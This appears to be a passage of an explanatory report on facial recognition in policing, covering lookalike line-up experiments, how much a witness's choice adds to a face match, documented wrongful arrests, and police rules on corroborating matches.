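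The line-ups also differed in more than gallery size. Students saw the largest-gallery line-ups only in the second half of the study, for which the researchers had replaced two of the six culprits. Students chose fillers more often in those line-ups, which a closer lookalike would not obviously cause. Perhaps the new culprits were harder to remember, or these students were more willing to choose somebody.

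Counting only the line-ups in which students chose somebody can allow for this. If the innocent suspect were no more likely to be chosen than a filler, he would receive a sixth of the choices, or 17%. He received 20% with the two smaller galleries and 32% with the largest. The rise from 20% to 32% is near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce, so the study is better evidence that a close lookalike attracts mistaken choices than of how quickly the risk grows with gallery size.

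Real galleries are far larger than those in the study. The British national database has nearly 800 times as many photographs as the largest of them, although only people of roughly the same age, sex and ethnicity are likely to be close lookalikes. Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in practice. They also think it would persist if a trained examiner chose the suspect from the top candidates, because in a large gallery all of those candidates tend to look more like the culprit.

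A blurred probe image might weaken the effect. The researchers searched with clear photographs, so the software found men who resembled the culprit. Given a poor CCTV still, it may return a man who resembles the blurred image but not the culprit, and a witness who saw the culprit up close could easily reject him. The students also relied heavily on hairstyle, which the software is meant to give less weight, so its closest match won't always look closest to a witness.

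### What the students' confidence showed

Students who chose somebody rated their confidence from 1 to 10. They averaged 7.5 when the culprit was present. With an innocent man, they averaged 5.8 if he came from the gallery of 500, 5.4 if he came from the gallery of 5,000, and 6.2 if he came from the largest gallery. Argueta and colleagues conclude that larger galleries make people more confident in their mistakes.

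The evidence for this is mixed. Confidence was clearly higher with the largest gallery than with the middle one, but not clearly higher than with the smallest. The averages also include students who chose fillers, so they do not measure how confident students were about the lookalike.

Witnesses' confidence was still somewhat informative, since it was highest when the culprit was in the line-up. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that courts are wrong to disregard confidence altogether, partly because it can also help clear an innocent suspect. But investigators should probably give it less weight after a face search, because a close lookalike may seem familiar to the witness for the same reason the culprit would.

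### Two pieces of evidence, or one and a bit

Odds can express how much a witness's choice adds to the evidence against a suspect. Suppose phone records lead police investigating a robbery to a man, and similar records have pointed to the culprit half the time. The odds that he is the robber are 1 to 1. Police then put him in a line-up, and the witness picks him.

In the experiment, students picked the culprit about 55% of the time when he was in the line-up, and any one filler about 7% of the time, on average, when he was not. A witness should pick an innocent man whom police found through his phone about as often as a filler. The witness is therefore 55 ÷ 7, or 7.9, times as likely to pick him if he is guilty as if he is innocent, and the odds that he is guilty rise to 7.9 to 1. The phone record and the witness's choice are independent here, because an innocent man's phone record has no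 bearing on whether he looks like the robber.

Now suppose that police found the man through a face search, and that half of such matches are right, so the odds again start at 1 to 1. But an innocent man in this line-up is a lookalike, whom the students picked about 20% of the time, so the witness's choice multiplies the odds by only 55 ÷ 20.

| How police found the man | Witness picks him if guilty | Witness picks him if innocent | Odds after she picks him | Chance he is innocent |
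|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records | 55% | 7% | 7.9 to 1 | 11% |
| Face search, lookalike as in the experiment | 55% | 20% | 2.8 to 1 | 27% |
| Face search, near-double | 55% | 55% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The last row is an extreme case in which the innocent man looks so much like the robber that the witness cannot tell them apart, so her choice adds nothing to the evidence from the match, however certain she is. An investigator who treated the match and her choice as independent would still put the chance that he was innocent at 11%.

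The general rule is

odds after both = odds after the match × (chance she picks him if guilty ÷ chance she picks him if innocent *and selected by the search*).

The words in italics are easy to forget, but anyone who leaves them out will use the 7% figure for an ordinary innocent man instead of the figure for a lookalike.

The mistake matters most when the match is weak. In the earlier invented example, 38% of top-ranked faces were correct in the system without a threshold. A witness's choice would raise that to about 63%, but an investigator who assumed independence would think it was 83%. In the system with a threshold, 93% of leads were correct before any line-up, and a witness's choice would raise that to about 97%. The investigator would be right to be fairly confident in that case, but mostly because of the software's accuracy rather than the witness's choice.

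A witness can still be useful even though she is judging the same face, because she may have seen it in better light or from a different angle than the camera. She may also remember a voice, a limp or a tattoo that the image does not show, which would be separate evidence if she mentioned it before seeing the line-up.

### Software compared with witnesses

The students had studied several photographs of the culprit about a minute earlier, whereas a real witness may have glimpsed the robber for a few seconds, weeks before. In *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification* (Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues, 2024), 237 adults watched six videos of real crimes, in which the culprit's face was visible for an average of 8.5 seconds. After each video and a distracting task of about 75 seconds, they saw a six-person line-up, with or without the culprit. The researchers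 also used FaceNet, an open-source recognition system, to compare frames from the same videos with the same line-up photographs.

| | Chose the culprit when present | Chose the innocent suspect when culprit absent |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses, clear videos | 34% | 15% |
| Witnesses, unclear videos | 24% | 28% |
| FaceNet, clear videos | 43% | 11% |
| FaceNet, unclear videos | 39% | 15% |

After an unclear video, participants were slightly more likely to pick an innocent suspect than a guilty one, so their choice would not have been evidence for a match. The innocent suspects were again lookalikes, but people had chosen them from a small pool by rating their similarity to the culprit. Those ratings were low, with averages across the faces of about 17 to 35 out of 100, so even a modest likeness may mislead a witness who remembers the culprit's face poorly.

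FaceNet separated guilty from innocent suspects better than the participants did. Kleider-Offutt and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the software had the video frames and the participants had only their memories. The comparison is reasonable for an investigator deciding whether to rely on the software or an eyewitness, but it doesn't show whether people or software are better at matching faces.

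The experiment provides little evidence about how often a police search is right, because FaceNet compared each frame with only six faces rather than searching a large gallery. The experiment also had only six culprits, and the many frames from one video all show the same man, so they are not separate tests of the software. FaceNet's advantage was clear for the videos with Black culprits but not for those with white or Hispanic culprits.

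FaceNet's strongest matches were all correct, and Kleider-Offutt and colleagues suggest that, if other studies confirm this, police might put people with strong matches in line-ups first. That would probably keep many innocent people out of line-ups. But in a search of millions of faces, a few strangers could also score that highly, and those lookalikes would be the most likely to fool the witness. The experiment never showed a witness the result of a search, so it didn't measure how often a witness would confirm a false match.

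### Whether a better line-up would help

The obvious remedy is to use better fillers. Colloff, Wade and Strange explain that witnesses tend to choose a suspect who stands out, whether he is guilty or innocent. The usual advice is to choose fillers who fit the witness's description. But according to *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity*, descriptions leave out a great deal, and people do not easily put a face's overall look into words. A face search picks up much of what the description misses.

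An officer can't detect this bias just by looking at the six photographs. In the Notre Dame experiment, the innocent suspect's resemblance to the fillers was about the same whichever gallery he came from. He stood out only in how closely he resembled the culprit. Police would have to compare every face in the line-up with the probe image and find fillers who resembled it about as closely as the suspect did.

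The other people on the candidate list would be risky fillers, because if the match is wrong, one of them might be the culprit. Police could instead use lookalikes who were in prison at the time of the crime, or artificial faces like those discussed in *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups*. But fillers who look more like the suspect would also make it harder for a witness to pick out a guilty one. Suppose they cut correct choices from 55% to 40% but spread mistaken ones evenly, so that an innocent suspect's risk of being picked fell from 20% to about 10%. A witness picking the suspect would then multiply the odds of guilt by about 4 instead of 2.8, but more culprits would escape identification.

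Blind administration means that the officer showing the photographs does not know which one is the suspect, so he cannot hint at whom to pick. The National Academies describe the case of Uriah Courtney, who served eight years for a sexual assault before DNA cleared him. The officer running his line-up knew who the suspect was. The victim first said that Courtney's photograph was "most similar" and put her confidence at 60%, but by the trial she was sure. A blind officer who recorded her first answer would have helped with both problems. If a face search has returned an innocent lookalike, though, a blind officer will still show the witness that person's photograph.

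Showing the photographs one at a time is unlikely to solve the problem either. The Notre Dame students saw them that way, and a large field study found little difference between showing photographs singly and together when police followed other good practices, according to *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*.

### Evidence before the line-up

Asking for other evidence before a line-up deals with the problem more directly, because it keeps most innocent lookalikes away from the witness. Suppose police have 1,000 matches, half of them right. If every matched person goes into a line-up, then at the rates from the experiment, witnesses pick 275 culprits and 100 innocent people. Now suppose police hold a line-up only when they find other evidence, such as a phone record or stolen goods, and they find it for half of the culprits and 5% of the innocent people. Witnesses then pick about 138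 culprits and five innocent people.

Under the rule, police lose half of the correct identifications, but they have other evidence against every culprit who remains. The rule works only if that evidence does not depend on the suspect's appearance.

American police have often held line-ups on much less than a face match. *Raising the Standard of Evidence for Initiating an Identification Procedure* (McCoy and Katzman, 2021) cites a 2011 survey in which 47% of officers said they would put somebody in a line-up on a hunch. The American Law Institute has proposed requiring a "strong basis" for suspicion, while the American Psychology-Law Society recommends "evidence-based suspicion", which McCoy and Katzman prefer. Neither standard specifies whether a face match is enough by itself, though Indiana law now requires other evidence.

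Police can make a simple check of the photographs before they approach a witness. Argueta and colleagues note that if the gallery holds several pictures of the candidate and only one ranks near the top, the person in the probe image may not be in the gallery. They also recommend using a line-up photograph taken as close as possible to the time of the crime, which police did not do in some cases that ended in wrongful arrests. Using a different photograph from the one the software matched would also help, because some of the likeness may come from the lighting or expression in that picture.

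Police could also skip the line-up and rely on other evidence, but they would lose a chance to clear somebody, because a witness's failure to pick the candidate is evidence that the match is wrong. In the experiment, students chose a filler about 15% of the time when the culprit was present and 42% of the time when the lookalike from the largest gallery replaced him. If a match has a 50% chance of being right and the witness chooses a filler, that chance falls to about 26%. If she chooses nobody, it falls only to about 45%. An investigator who counts a positive choice as confirmation but blames the other two outcomes on poor memory will believe too many matches.

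If the crime is on video, a reviewer can compare the footage directly with photographs instead of relying on memory. Reviewers usually compare it with a photograph of the suspect alone, but *Face Matching Lineups* (Yuen, 2024) adds fillers. A reviewer who chooses a filler has clearly made a mistake, which the usual comparison could not expose. The suspect may still be the closest lookalike in the set, so police would need to choose fillers as carefully as they would for a witness, and would need the same separate evidence.

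## Wrongful arrests after a face match

Police can arrest an innocent person if they accept a false match without looking for separate evidence. Court papers, official statements and news reports describe five such arrests in enough detail to follow each from the face search to the discovery of the mistake. Four were in the United States and one was in England. Much of the detail comes from the people arrested and their lawyers, and courts have tested little of it.

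### Arrests that a witness seemed to confirm

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. According to Robertson's *Detroit man sues police for wrongfully arresting him based on facial recognition*, a search using a grainy still from the shop's security video had returned his driving licence photograph. Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan, had picked him out of hundreds of candidates. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes part of her explanation, given under oath in 2023: "I loved his facial hair growth pattern, the thickness of his lips".

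Coulson had evidently looked closely at the faces, so she does not seem to have simply accepted what the software returned. But a careful examiner who looks through hundreds of lookalikes has a good chance of finding one whose lips and beard match.

Police then put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security guard who had not seen the theft and so could not check the match from memory. Officers held Williams overnight before showing him two images from the video, and he told them, "No, this is not me", as Jones (2026) recounts in *The Face of Criminality*. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023) by his lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, officers later admitted that the computer had got it wrong. Detroit settled the case in 2024.

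Police had a worse image in Christopher Gatlin's case. In late 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis. A camera on a parked bus filmed them, but one attacker wore a hood and a surgical mask. Although the search system's manual called for a high-quality image, Detective Matthew Shute used a still from the video to search a database of more than 250,000 custody photographs. The software returned several names, including Gatlin's. Shute built a case against him, although Gatlin had no apparent connection with the scene.

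Feldman had a brain injury from the attack and told officers he remembered very little. Body-camera video shows him discarding Gatlin's photograph and pointing to another man, presumably a filler. The officers did not accept that answer. One of them encouraged him to picture the two men in a stocking cap. He then picked Gatlin, which agreed with the software's match, and the officers accepted that choice. Feldman's first choice was evidence against the match, though weak because he remembered so little.

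Police had no other evidence when they filed a complaint against Gatlin. They had first approached him eight months after the attack, so he could not prove where he had been that morning. He spent 16 months in jail according to The Washington Post, or 17 according to The Kansas City Defender's *St. Louis Police Authoritarian AI Program Leads to Innocent Black Man Caged*. Part of that time came after a conditional release, during which he cut off his ankle monitor.

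The video of the line-up became known only months after the arrest, when an officer mentioned it in a deposition. In February 2024, a judge watched it and excluded the identification. Shute conceded in court that the steps he took were not a reliable way to identify a suspect, and prosecutors dropped the charges the following month. The claims in Gatlin's later lawsuit are still allegations, not court findings.

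### Arrests on an officer's own comparison

Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. In December 2019, somebody impersonating a customer withdrew cash from a SunTrust branch in Potomac. The bank's investigator obtained stills from the security cameras. He later told police that a response to an alert on a service called Crimedex had suggested Williams, "using facial recognition software". According to a letter the ACLU (2026) sent to the county's police chief, he did not say who had run the search, which still they had used or how many other candidates had come up.

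One detective wrote in an email that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and would need "a separate verification". The ACLU found no sign that anyone carried one out. Another detective compared the stills with Williams's old arrest photographs, decided that they showed the same woman and applied for charges. He noted that police in Oklahoma had arrested her in 2017 for writing bad cheques. That record may have influenced him, as a similar one influenced the volunteers in the Towson experiment.

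Her police record also gave reason to doubt the match, because it listed a job in Oklahoma and old addresses in Ohio and Colorado but no contact with Maryland. Suppose a match has an even chance of being right, and 20% of people who defraud a Maryland branch live far away, compared with 90% of innocent lookalikes in a national database. A distant address then multiplies the odds by 20 ÷ 90, which lowers the chance that the match is right from 50% to 18%. These percentages are invented, but most innocent people returned by a nationwide search will live somewhere else. Distance should therefore count against a match until police find evidence that the person traveled to the area.

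Williams's Facebook posts placed her in Oklahoma at the time of the withdrawals, and the detectives could have asked for her phone and bank records. Guards at a military base in Oklahoma found the warrant during an identity check in June 2021, when her daughter was delivering food there. Her lawyer was ready to call several alibi witnesses, and prosecutors in three Maryland counties dropped their cases between October and December. The ACLU accepts that the deadline for a malicious prosecution claim has passed, so a court may never test the ACLU's account, though it rests partly on documents from the bank and the detectives.

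Detectives in Angela Lipps's case misunderstood which image had been run through facial recognition software. In spring 2025, a woman used false identity cards to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake card through Clearview AI's software, which returned a social media picture of Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance stills, as their chief admitted in March 2026, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

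A Fargo detective then looked at Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence. According to a report by the broadcaster WDAY, reposted by the forum user rainwall, he wrote in the charging document that she appeared to be the suspect based on her facial features, body type and hair. Lipps alleges that the detective failed to review her travel or financial records and ignored her neck tattoo, which the woman in the footage did not have.

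US marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025. Her lawyer produced bank records supporting her account that she was in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped the charges in December, after she spent nearly six months in custody. The match may not explain all of that time, because part of her detention in Tennessee also concerned unrelated probation violations, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

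Fargo denies that the detective presented the match as a positive identification or that he did no further investigation. The city admits that its police had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

By November 2025, British forces had recorded no wrongful arrest from a search of the national database. Two months later, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police had matched him with CCTV footage of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Officers held him for nearly ten hours, according to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*.

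Choudhury offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, according to Antena 3's *L-a confundat algoritmul*, a Romanian report on the Guardian's coverage. He was in the database because police had arrested him in 2021 after somebody assaulted him on a night out. They released him without further action.

Choudhury says the burglar looked about ten years younger than him, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. Thames Valley Police says the arrest rested on the investigating officers' "own visual assessment" and that the technology "did not determine the arrest", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *AI facial recognition technology wrongly targets innocent citizen*. The officers may have seen a likeness because they compared the burglar with the 2021 photograph, in which Choudhury was several years younger. Later enquiries ruled him out. The force has apologised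 for the distress but maintains the arrest was lawful, and Choudhury is seeking damages.

British police can usually arrest somebody on reasonable suspicion without a warrant, so an officer's comparison may be the last check on a match before an arrest. The officers who make the arrest may know even less about the match. Hampshire Police arrested Choudhury for Thames Valley, so its officers were acting on another force's judgement.

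### When the software finds the right face

A more accurate algorithm would not have prevented every wrongful arrest. Miami police held Jason Vernau for three days in July 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software had correctly identified him, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a genuine $1,500 cheque at the same branch on the same day. His lawyer says that police checked neither the time of the transaction nor his bank accounts.

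In Florida, a sex offender sent an undercover officer two photographs copied from another man's Facebook page. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched for the face, identified the other man and arrested him, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. Something similar may have happened to Lipps, since it is unclear whose photograph was on the fake card.

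A reviewer cannot catch this kind of mistake by comparing faces, because both images show the same person. Such a match counts as correct in tests of algorithms and reviewers. The investigator still has to establish that the person in the image committed the offence.

### What police told the courts

A judge can question a weak identification only if police explain where it came from. In the four cases below, police did not mention the face search in the document supporting the arrest. The wording for Randal Reid, a Georgia man who spent nearly a week in jail on a Louisiana warrant, comes from Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*, and the account of Alain Vizcay Osorio's case comes from Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*.

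| Person arrested | How police accounted for the identification |
|---|---|
| Christopher Gatlin | He "has been identified" |
| Kimberlee Williams | "The bank investigator developed Williams as the suspect" |
| Randal Reid | "A credible source" |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | The detective had found his photograph using investigative tools |

A magistrate could easily have taken any of these to mean that somebody knew the suspect or that police had gathered evidence. Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer at the Innocence Project, told The Daily Record (2026) that officers who don't mention the facial recognition search are "hiding or burying the unreliable step".

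A court has ruled on this issue in Osorio's case. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspect cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. A detective ran the man's face through facial recognition software, which returned Osorio's custody photograph and a Facebook profile under a different name. Osorio lived in Nebraska and later showed that he had been working there that day, so prosecutors dropped the charges against him.

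In November 2026, a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also saw "good reason" to think that a full account of the identification would have prevented the warrant. At this stage, the judge must assume that Osorio's allegations are true. The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided the facts.

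Police can also mislead a court by misdescribing the search. A Florida police report stated that the software was 93% confident that Robert Dillon had tried to lure a child out of a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). Dillon lived about 300 miles away. The 93% was a similarity score, and someone who mistakes it for a probability will see little left to check.

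Dillon's lawsuit describes much that police could have checked. An officer had photographed the security footage on a screen with his phone, and the resulting probe image was blurred and partly in shadow. The suspect had collected food ordered in advance, so the restaurant probably had an account name and payment details. The manager recognised the suspect as a regular customer. Police did search licence plate records from around the time of the incident and found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the town. Prosecutors dropped the case after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work that day.

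### What the Washington Post found in police records

The Post's investigation, published in January 2025, suggests that the practice of making arrests without corroborating a face match extends beyond a few careless officers. Its reporters identified 75 American police departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, usually against their own policies.

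Of the 23 departments with usable records, 15 (65%) had made arrests without corroborating a face match. If all 17 departments with unclear records had always corroborated their matches, the share would be 15 of 40, or 38%, and if none had, it would be 80%. These percentages count departments rather than arrests, so a department with one such arrest counts the same as one with a hundred. Departments that refused to share records may have been better or worse.

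Some officers wrote as if a face match were conclusive. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another said police used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief. These reports are the closest thing in the investigation to written evidence that officers trusted the software too much. But officers write reports partly to persuade prosecutors and judges, so they may have overstated their certainty.

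The police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested people in four cases without independent corroboration. One person had pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were pending. The local prosecutor defended the practice, saying officers had to be able to use "common sense and available methods". Osorio was in custody on a Florence warrant when the Post published that defence.

The Post also examined the eight wrongful arrests known at the time. According to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025), police had failed to check alibis in six of them, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three, and ignored contradictory evidence in two. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

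### Why the number of known cases says little about risk

As of April 2026, the ACLU had counted 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States. By June, the count was at least 15, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. In September, Clare Garvie, now at the Policing Project, put it at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

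The count has doubled since the Post's investigation, but the rate of wrongful arrests may not have, because a case can be added years after the arrest. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, and her case joined the count in 2026. Lists may also differ over whom to include. The Post counted Vernau, although the software had identified him correctly.

A wrongful arrest joins the list only if someone establishes that the person was innocent, finds out that police used a face search and makes the case public. For an earlier investigation, *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests*, the Post obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in which police in 15 states had used the software. Officers routinely failed to tell defendants about it. No count of wrongful arrests would include an innocent person who accepted a plea bargain without learning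 of the search.

The number of arrests that follow a match is also unknown. The table shows how differently 16 known cases could be interpreted under three sets of invented assumptions.

| Arrests after a match | Wrongful arrests that become public | Total wrongful arrests | Share of arrests that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 32 | 0.03% |
| 20,000 | 1 in 10 | 160 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 800 | 16% |

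The 16 cases are consistent with both the top row, which a police chief could cite to show that the technology is very safe, and the bottom row, which a campaigner could cite to show that it is dangerous.

The known cases are probably also unusual. Kimberlee Williams, Lipps, Choudhury, Dillon and Osorio all lived far from the crime, which made it easier to show they had been elsewhere. Gatlin was staying in the same city, had no alibi and needed more than two years to clear his name. Somebody like him with a less determined lawyer might have been convicted, so the known cases may not include some of the most serious mistakes.

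Seven of the eight people in the Post's investigation were Black, which is consistent with tests in which some algorithms had higher false match rates for Black people. But the figure also depends on whose photographs are in the databases and whom police search for, which makes it hard to interpret. Kimberlee Williams is white, so the risk is not confined to Black people.

A list of wrongful arrests also can't show how often police arrest the right person. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators used facial recognition along with phone location data and social media posts, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. Other officers have presumably arrested the right person on a match alone. To measure the risk of relying only on a match, researchers would need to follow every arrest made after one, including those that ended in a sound conviction.

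The cases are much better evidence of how a false match gets past human review than of automation bias. One well-documented arrest is enough to show that review doesn't always stop a false match, and the documents often show where the check failed. The evidence of automation bias is weaker because nobody knows what the same officer would have thought of the same face if it had come from an informant.

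### Whether to blame the software or the investigation

Police and the industry reply that bad investigations caused these arrests. The trade publication Biometric Update titled its response to the Post *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the Florida system that returned Dillon in a search, says that its results are never "matches" and that police must investigate independently. According to ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026), Gatlin has added Amazon's cloud computing business to his lawsuit over the software it supplied, and the company replies that its terms forbid police to use the software in criminal investigations.

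Much of this is compatible with the overtrust account, which is also about what people do with a result. The ACLU, too, argues that basic enquiries would have cleared Kimberlee Williams and Dillon. West Fargo's police offer some support for the reply, because they had the same lead to Lipps as Fargo's police but decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anybody. The comparison is imperfect because West Fargo's police knew they had searched only the photograph from the fake card, while Fargo's detectives thought West Fargo had also searched the surveillance stills.

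But the reply does not explain why the investigations failed. Before the facial recognition search in Gatlin's case, Shute had studied the videos, visited homeless shelters and called the victim repeatedly. Afterwards, police relied on a line-up with a witness who could hardly remember the attack. A lazy detective would not have done the earlier work. The match seems to have changed what Shute thought he still needed to find out, although months without a suspect may also have made him eager to close the case.

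Overtrust does not explain every wrongful arrest. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a detective recorded his doubts, but the case went ahead. He may have meant to check the match and run out of time, or assumed that his colleague would do it. The bank, the unknown person who ran the search and the detectives could each have thought that somebody else was responsible for verifying the match. Better training about error rates would do little to fix these problems.

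A detective who compares the photographs may also sincerely believe he has corroborated the match. It is fair to say that police failed to investigate, but some officers seem to have thought that comparing the photographs counted as investigating.

Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's live facial recognition system matched him with a man the casino had banned. The arrest is hard to blame on a lack of enquiries, because Killinger showed the officer a valid driving licence. The officer rejected it because Killinger's height seemed to differ by a couple of inches from the one listed, according to Biometric Update's *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance*. The officer also suggested that somebody at the state's licensing department might have been part of a conspiracy.

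A detective later watched video of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. The casino's security director testified that about 10% of the system's alerts were false, while a former guard put the figure at up to half. Even at 10%, a valid licence in a name other than the banned man's should have made the officer doubt the alert, but he trusted the match over the evidence he had that could have cleared Killinger.

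## Rules on review and corroboration, and whether police follow them

Most American police agencies that use facial recognition treat a match as a lead, not as grounds for arrest, as Clare Garvie explains in a 2023 article published by NACDL, the national association of defence lawyers. The Michigan State Police, whose examiner picked out Robert Williams, print this rule in capital letters at the top of their match reports. The New York Police Department (NYPD) forbids officers to arrest somebody or seek a warrant on a match alone, and its current policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), also forbids stops on that basis.

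Police have made wrongful arrests despite such rules. Some officers broke them, but the rules also permit more than they appear to.

### How much evidence a match needs

The Michigan and New York rules both call for "further investigation" without specifying what kind or how much. According to NACDL, the only further step police in New Jersey took before arresting Nijeer Parks was to have a detective compare the suspect's photograph with Parks's mugshot. NYPD detectives investigating a theft of socks texted a match to a witness and asked whether this was the man who had often been in the store. In both cases, an officer could claim to have had evidence beyond the match.

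*A Forensic Without the Science*, Garvie's longer report for the Center on Privacy & Technology, concludes that police have used matches as probable cause despite assurances to the contrary. Her article suggests that a better rule is hard to write because no study had measured how often a whole police search, including both the algorithm and the officer, is right. Without that measurement, nobody could work out how much extra evidence a match needed.

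Suppose a force wants to be 90% sure before it arrests somebody, and 38% of its matches are right, as in the invented system without a threshold. It then needs further evidence that is about 15 times as likely to turn up if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent. A witness's choice from a line-up is much weaker than that, since the Notre Dame students were only about 2.8 times as likely to pick the culprit as a close lookalike. A phone record might be enough. If 80% of culprits' phones were near the scene, but only 2% of innocent candidates' phones were, a phone record placing the suspect there would be 40 times as likely if he were guilty. Matches supported by such a record would be right about 96% of the time.

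A police force cannot do this calculation without knowing how often its matches are right. It can still decide which kinds of evidence count, and Detroit has partly done so.

### Detroit's rule on line-ups and warrants

Detroit has forbidden arrests based solely on a match since 2019. But in 2023 its police arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking after a victim picked her from a photo line-up that followed a face search. She was eight months pregnant, and police held her for 11 hours, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

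The city accepted a stricter rule in 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. According to the ACLU's summary, police may not hold a line-up based on a match unless they also have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. They also may not arrest somebody based solely on a match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. The city agreed to train its officers and to audit the cases since 2017 in which police had used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

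Independent evidence cannot rest on the person's appearance, so an officer's own comparison of the photographs does not count. A force that copies Detroit's rule should state this exclusion explicitly, because detectives charged Kimberlee Williams on the basis of such a comparison.

Detroit police ran 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of the nine produced a lead. Biometric Update attributes part of the fall to the settlement, although searches were already declining before it.

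Fewer searches mean fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, but these numbers cannot show whether each search has become less risky. Even if one search in 100 led to a wrongful arrest, there would be about a 91% chance that nine searches led to none. Victoria Camille, a member of the board that oversees the police, welcomed the drop in searches and called the technology a last resort. Some of the searches police no longer make might have identified a culprit, but the figures do not show how many.

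### What inspectors found in New York

On 17 November 2026, New York City's Department of Investigation, which has an inspector general for the NYPD, published a report on the force's facial recognition searches. NYPD policy requires a second person to review a possible match and a supervisor to approve it before an investigator receives it.

Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reports that the NYPD's Intelligence Division marked about 33% of the searches it recorded in 2024 and 2025 as having had no supervisory review. The article does not say how many searches the division ran, so the number of unreviewed searches cannot be calculated from it. The 33% does not apply to the roughly 26,000 searches in the title, which a different unit, the Facial Identification Section, ran in 2025.

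The inspectors also found the written requirements ambiguous. If a supervisor has to approve only potential matches, some of the 33% may be searches that found no potential match and needed no approval. Some units had failed to document their peer reviews, so the inspectors could not easily tell whether anyone had done them.

The inspectors made 17 recommendations, including consistent supervisory approval of potential matches. The NYPD told The Chief that it was reviewing their report (*NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*). The department has since brought the Intelligence Division's searches together in one centre and moved requests into a central case management system.

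That change could help prevent a mistake like the arrest of Trevis Williams in April 2025. A detective investigating public lewdness sent a surveillance video to the Facial Identification Section, which found no match. According to a complaint by the Legal Aid Society (2025), whose lawyers represented Williams, she recorded a few hours later that the section had found a possible match, but case records show that it came from a unit in the Intelligence Division.

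As with the Metropolitan Police's searches of the national database, a match that follows a failed search is less trustworthy, because the first search has already found many of the culprits. Suppose the invented system with a threshold returns nobody, and a second system, equally accurate but with unrelated mistakes, then searches the same gallery. About 60% of the second system's matches would be wrong, compared with 7% of the first's. The share would be lower if the second system searched a gallery that included people missing from the first. An investigator who does not know about the failed search cannot allow for this.

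A witness picked Williams from a set of photographs, according to the Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025). An NYPD spokesperson said officers "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using" facial recognition. Williams's arrest is consistent with that statement, because police also had the witness's identification. But Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he says police were looking for a man who was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody, and his lawyer says prosecutors continued the case after seeing evidence that Williams was nowhere near the scene. The court eventually dismissed the charge.

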